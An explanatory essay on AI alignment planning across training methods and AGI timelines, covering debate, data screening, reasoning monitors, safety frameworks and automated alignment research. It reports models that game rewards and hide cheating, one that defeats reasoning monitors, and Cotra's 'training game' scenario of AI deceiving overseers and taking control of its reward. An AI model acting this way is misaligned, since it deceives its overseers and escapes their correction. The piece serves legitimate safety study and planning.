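Human feedback depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. They need help with this as models take on harder work, and Google DeepMind is studying how AI can provide it. In one fact-checking experiment, evidence found by an AI helped human raters a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced their accuracy. The team also works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones so that its opponent can't find the one with the error. In a newer version,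 the opponent gives a probability for each smaller claim, and the dishonest debater has to identify a probability that is unreasonable, which it can't do if it has made its argument too tangled to follow.

Companies can also screen training data. This is easiest when the data is text that people or simple filters can check, but checking the content may not be enough. The same July 2025 research highlights report that one model passed on misaligned behaviour to another through training data made up only of numbers. This happened only when both models started with the same initial weights. A company could meet that condition if it trains successive versions from one starting point, using text from earlier versions.

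All three techniques fit the scaled method best, and the other routes would create different problems for each one:

| Alignment work | Scaled current method | Extended current method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Useful as long as hard tasks need written steps | The system could act on lessons stored in its weights without writing them down | May be impossible if the system doesn't reason in language |
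| Human feedback | People need more help as the work gets harder | Feedback may have to continue after release, including on private work for customers | Depends on whether rewards can shape the system's behaviour |
| Screening training data | Companies can filter the data before each run | Filters have to check new experience as the system learns from it | Text filters don't help if the system learns mainly from video or its own actions |

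Written reasoning could also become less useful for monitoring under the scaled method. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. That protection would disappear if a later model could do those tasks without writing the steps down. To prepare for this, Shah and Farquhar have developed a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without producing readable text. Their team has used it on a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually refining a passage instead of writing it one token at a time.

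### Fixing the method first

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra published an analysis of what would go wrong if an imaginary company trained AI with a method called "human feedback on diverse tasks". The company trains a model first to predict a wide range of data, then to imitate what people do on a computer, and finally to do many difficult tasks through reinforcement learning. People judge most of the results but can rely on automatic scores where these exist. Cotra chose this method because it needed no fundamentally new technique and was therefore a good guess at how companies might build transformative AI if it came soon.

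Cotra assumes that this method works well enough to produce transformative AI, that the company races to build the most capable model it can, and that it takes only basic safety measures. Under those assumptions, she concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not.

Cotra argues that a model able to do scientific research would also understand that it is an AI in training and how people decide its rewards. In some training tasks, it would earn more reward by misleading those people than by being honest, for example by hiding an error or telling them what they want to hear. Training would therefore favour a model that does whatever earns the most reward, including behaving well whenever it expects a safety test. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

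Improving the company's tests would mostly change which behaviour earns the most reward. Honesty would earn as much as deceiving people whenever that helped only if there were no situations left in which deception helped. Deception does limited damage during training, but once hundreds of thousands of copies are doing research that people barely understand, they could gain far more reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

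One critic, a doctoral student in machine learning, put the chance of this method producing an AI scientist at about zero. The student argued that research gives rare and unreliable feedback over very long periods, which reinforcement learning handles badly. Cotra had noted that more and more executives and researchers at AI companies believed something like this method could work soon. Progress in 2025 and 2026 favours Cotra on this point, though companies now rely much more on automatic graders than her analysis suggested, and no current system does all of a scientist's work.

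Google's penalty gives some support to the mechanism. The developers penalised visible signs of cheating, and the model learned to show fewer signs while cheating more. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage of Argon's reasoning in which the model decides not to hijack a compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run) because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI. This was the kind of reasoning that worried Cotra, though one passage doesn't show what the model would do if it expected nobody to find out. The results don't show that such models would try to take control.

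Cotra's analysis is useful for planning because each step depends on specific features of the training. Researchers can check now whether models know when they are being tested and whether penalties teach them to hide cheating. If AGI came from a method that didn't reward results, the step about playing the training game wouldn't follow, and someone would have to redo the analysis. Even in 2022, Cotra didn't consider the scenario the most likely. She expected slower progress, more specialised models and continuous learning from deployment.

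### What would carry over to a new method

Some alignment work doesn't depend on how a company trains its models. Good computer security makes it harder to steal any model's weights, and an incident response team could investigate any system's behaviour. Shah and Farquhar describe tests that use real situations from a model's deployment to see whether it will sabotage its work. A tester could run similar tests on any system that takes actions, although they might miss a system that hides its intentions well.

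Some theoretical results are equally general. The same team proved that any agent capable of a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of the world, and that researchers can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Debate might also carry over, if the new systems can argue in a form that people can judge.

Probes would need more rework, because a new kind of network would represent information differently. Researchers would have to find the warning signs again, but they could keep their software and their experience with probes.

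Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that companies will keep developing frontier AI in broadly today's way, according to the summary *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*. It also assumes that abilities won't jump suddenly when compute and research effort grow smoothly, so developers can test each safety method on slightly weaker systems first. In Steven Byrnes's scenario, a new method goes from its first impressive results to superintelligence within about two years, which would leave little time for such tests.

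### Preparing for early or late dates

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagines a company that expects AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn thought AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and argued that people whose median forecast is later should still give this more than a 10% chance. A short-timeline plan leaves no time for major discoveries, so it has to use improved versions of existing tools and assume that the basic training method won't change.

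Hobbhahn's plan has two minimum goals. The company must protect its model weights and research secrets from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly working against its developers. To help with the second, Hobbhahn wants companies to keep models' reasoning readable, even if that makes ordinary use twice as expensive and high-stakes use five times as expensive. Companies would also need to monitor models' reasoning and actions, and to understand much better when models deceive their developers. Hobbhahn suggests searching 100 million real responses for signs of deception.

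Hobbhahn calls these measures far from sufficient and notes an inconsistency in the plan, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to make the sacrifices needed to keep its models' reasoning readable. The date has held up well, since Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Holden Karnofsky also plans as if transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world much like today's. This approach, called "nearcasting", lets planners discuss existing companies and training methods. He prefers several useful measures to a single plan, and favours measures that help a little even if they only partly succeed and still help if people neglect the others.

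Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks too many people plan this way. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) gives a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years. Even with the highest chance over the shortest period, 10% by mid-2033, alignment work would have to be ready around the start of 2033, given the same six-month adoption time. Benson-Tilsen says that researchers have moved from projects lasting decades to projects lasting three to ten years, and that nearly everyone turns down proposals for longer ones because they expect AGI within a decade. Benson-Tilsen still held this view when looking back at the essay later. Signs against it would include AI that independently comes up with many interesting mathematical concepts, independently does insightful science, or matches language models using 300 times less data.

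Under the illustrative forecast, a project that starts now, takes one year and needs six months for adoption would be ready by mid-2028 and has an 87% chance of being ready before AGI. A five-year project with the same adoption time would be ready by mid-2032 and has a 49% chance, so it would have to be roughly 1.8 times as valuable when finished to be equally worth starting. The five-year project's chance falls to 29% if the scaled method is confirmed and rises to 69% if it is ruled out.

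Slow research therefore keeps much of its value even for someone whose readiness date is August 2027. It is also more likely to be useful if AGI needs a new method, because that would leave the most time. The comparison doesn't determine how to divide the work, since a fifth researcher on a neglected project may achieve more than the hundredth on a popular one.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues instead respond to the same uncertainty by favouring work that companies can add to current models whenever they need it, rather than basic research that might take many years to produce results. Benson-Tilsen objects that if everyone does this and AGI comes late, nobody will have done the slow research.

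Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing late could mean releasing dangerous systems without safeguards, whereas early spending on expertise and testing remains useful even if transformative AI does not arrive until 2050. But they warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of caution. Early preparation also takes resources away from current problems, and badly designed rules could block useful research or favour large companies.

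### Deadlines tied to capabilities

Companies can avoid choosing a date by deciding in advance which abilities will require stronger protections. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, and now also Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks. In its Gemini 4 Argon report, Google said it couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns the ability to evade human oversight. Anthropic's version is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

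In August, a capability threshold changed OpenAI's behaviour. On 7 August, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, so it restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction did not slow the company's research much.

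Thresholds still have to be set below the dangerous level to allow for adoption time. If a company starts building a safeguard only when a model becomes dangerous, the safeguard will be six months late. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so if the danger begins at a horizon of 2,000 hours, the company would need to start work at about 630 hours. If AI sped up progress so that horizons doubled every 1.8 months, they would grow tenfold in six months, and work would have to start at 200 hours. A threshold that gives enough warning at today's pace could therefore be too high if progress speeds up.

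Sarma and colleagues support tying safety measures to what a model can do before its release, but doubt that automatic triggers work. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and none of this changed policy dramatically. Mowshowitz sees a similar problem inside companies, which increasingly judge risk by weighing many tests together. That can work in a company with a strong safety culture, but a careless company can easily use it to approve anything. Mowshowitz considers the leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them is willing to commit to anything.

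The frameworks also cover misuse in more detail than alignment. Google DeepMind was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework, according to Shah and Farquhar. In November, Vincent Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of the company's highest-priority goals, includes no alignment goal. Anthropic may have internal ones, but outsiders can't use the roadmap to check whether its alignment work is on schedule.

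Companies may also reach the same threshold at different times. Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts. A month later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Alignment methods that every company needs have to be ready when the fastest company needs them.

### Handing the work to AI

Another approach is to have AI do most of the alignment research. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target and was making strong progress towards the second, which it expects to reach by March 2028. OpenAI is building an automated AI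 researcher partly because such a system could also work on alignment.

OpenAI met the first target under its own definition, which is fairly loose. It counts a system as a research intern if it can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't set a success rate. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

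An automated researcher that arrives in March 2028 would come seven months after the example's readiness date. Less capable systems can help before then, but alignment research is often hard to check, and METR's researchers did not find any of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models may therefore speed up alignment research less than capability research, where a program can often measure success.

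Timing is also a problem because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too. Such a system may itself be able to do lasting harm, so the company would need a way to trust it before relying on its alignment work. If it were misaligned, it could produce methods that look sound but leave its successors misaligned too. Hobbhahn's plan therefore concentrates on making the first such system trustworthy. That system could then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

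That would be a smaller task than aligning every later system. Shah and Farquhar have changed their team's work partly for this reason. They used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models, which they considered poor stand-ins for future AI. They now think the first systems that could greatly speed up AI research will probably be similar enough to current models for much of the work to transfer. This depends on those systems being built with the scaled method or a modest extension of it. OpenAI is less confident about what comes afterwards, saying that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to fully automated AI research and that alignment may not keep pace with capabilities.
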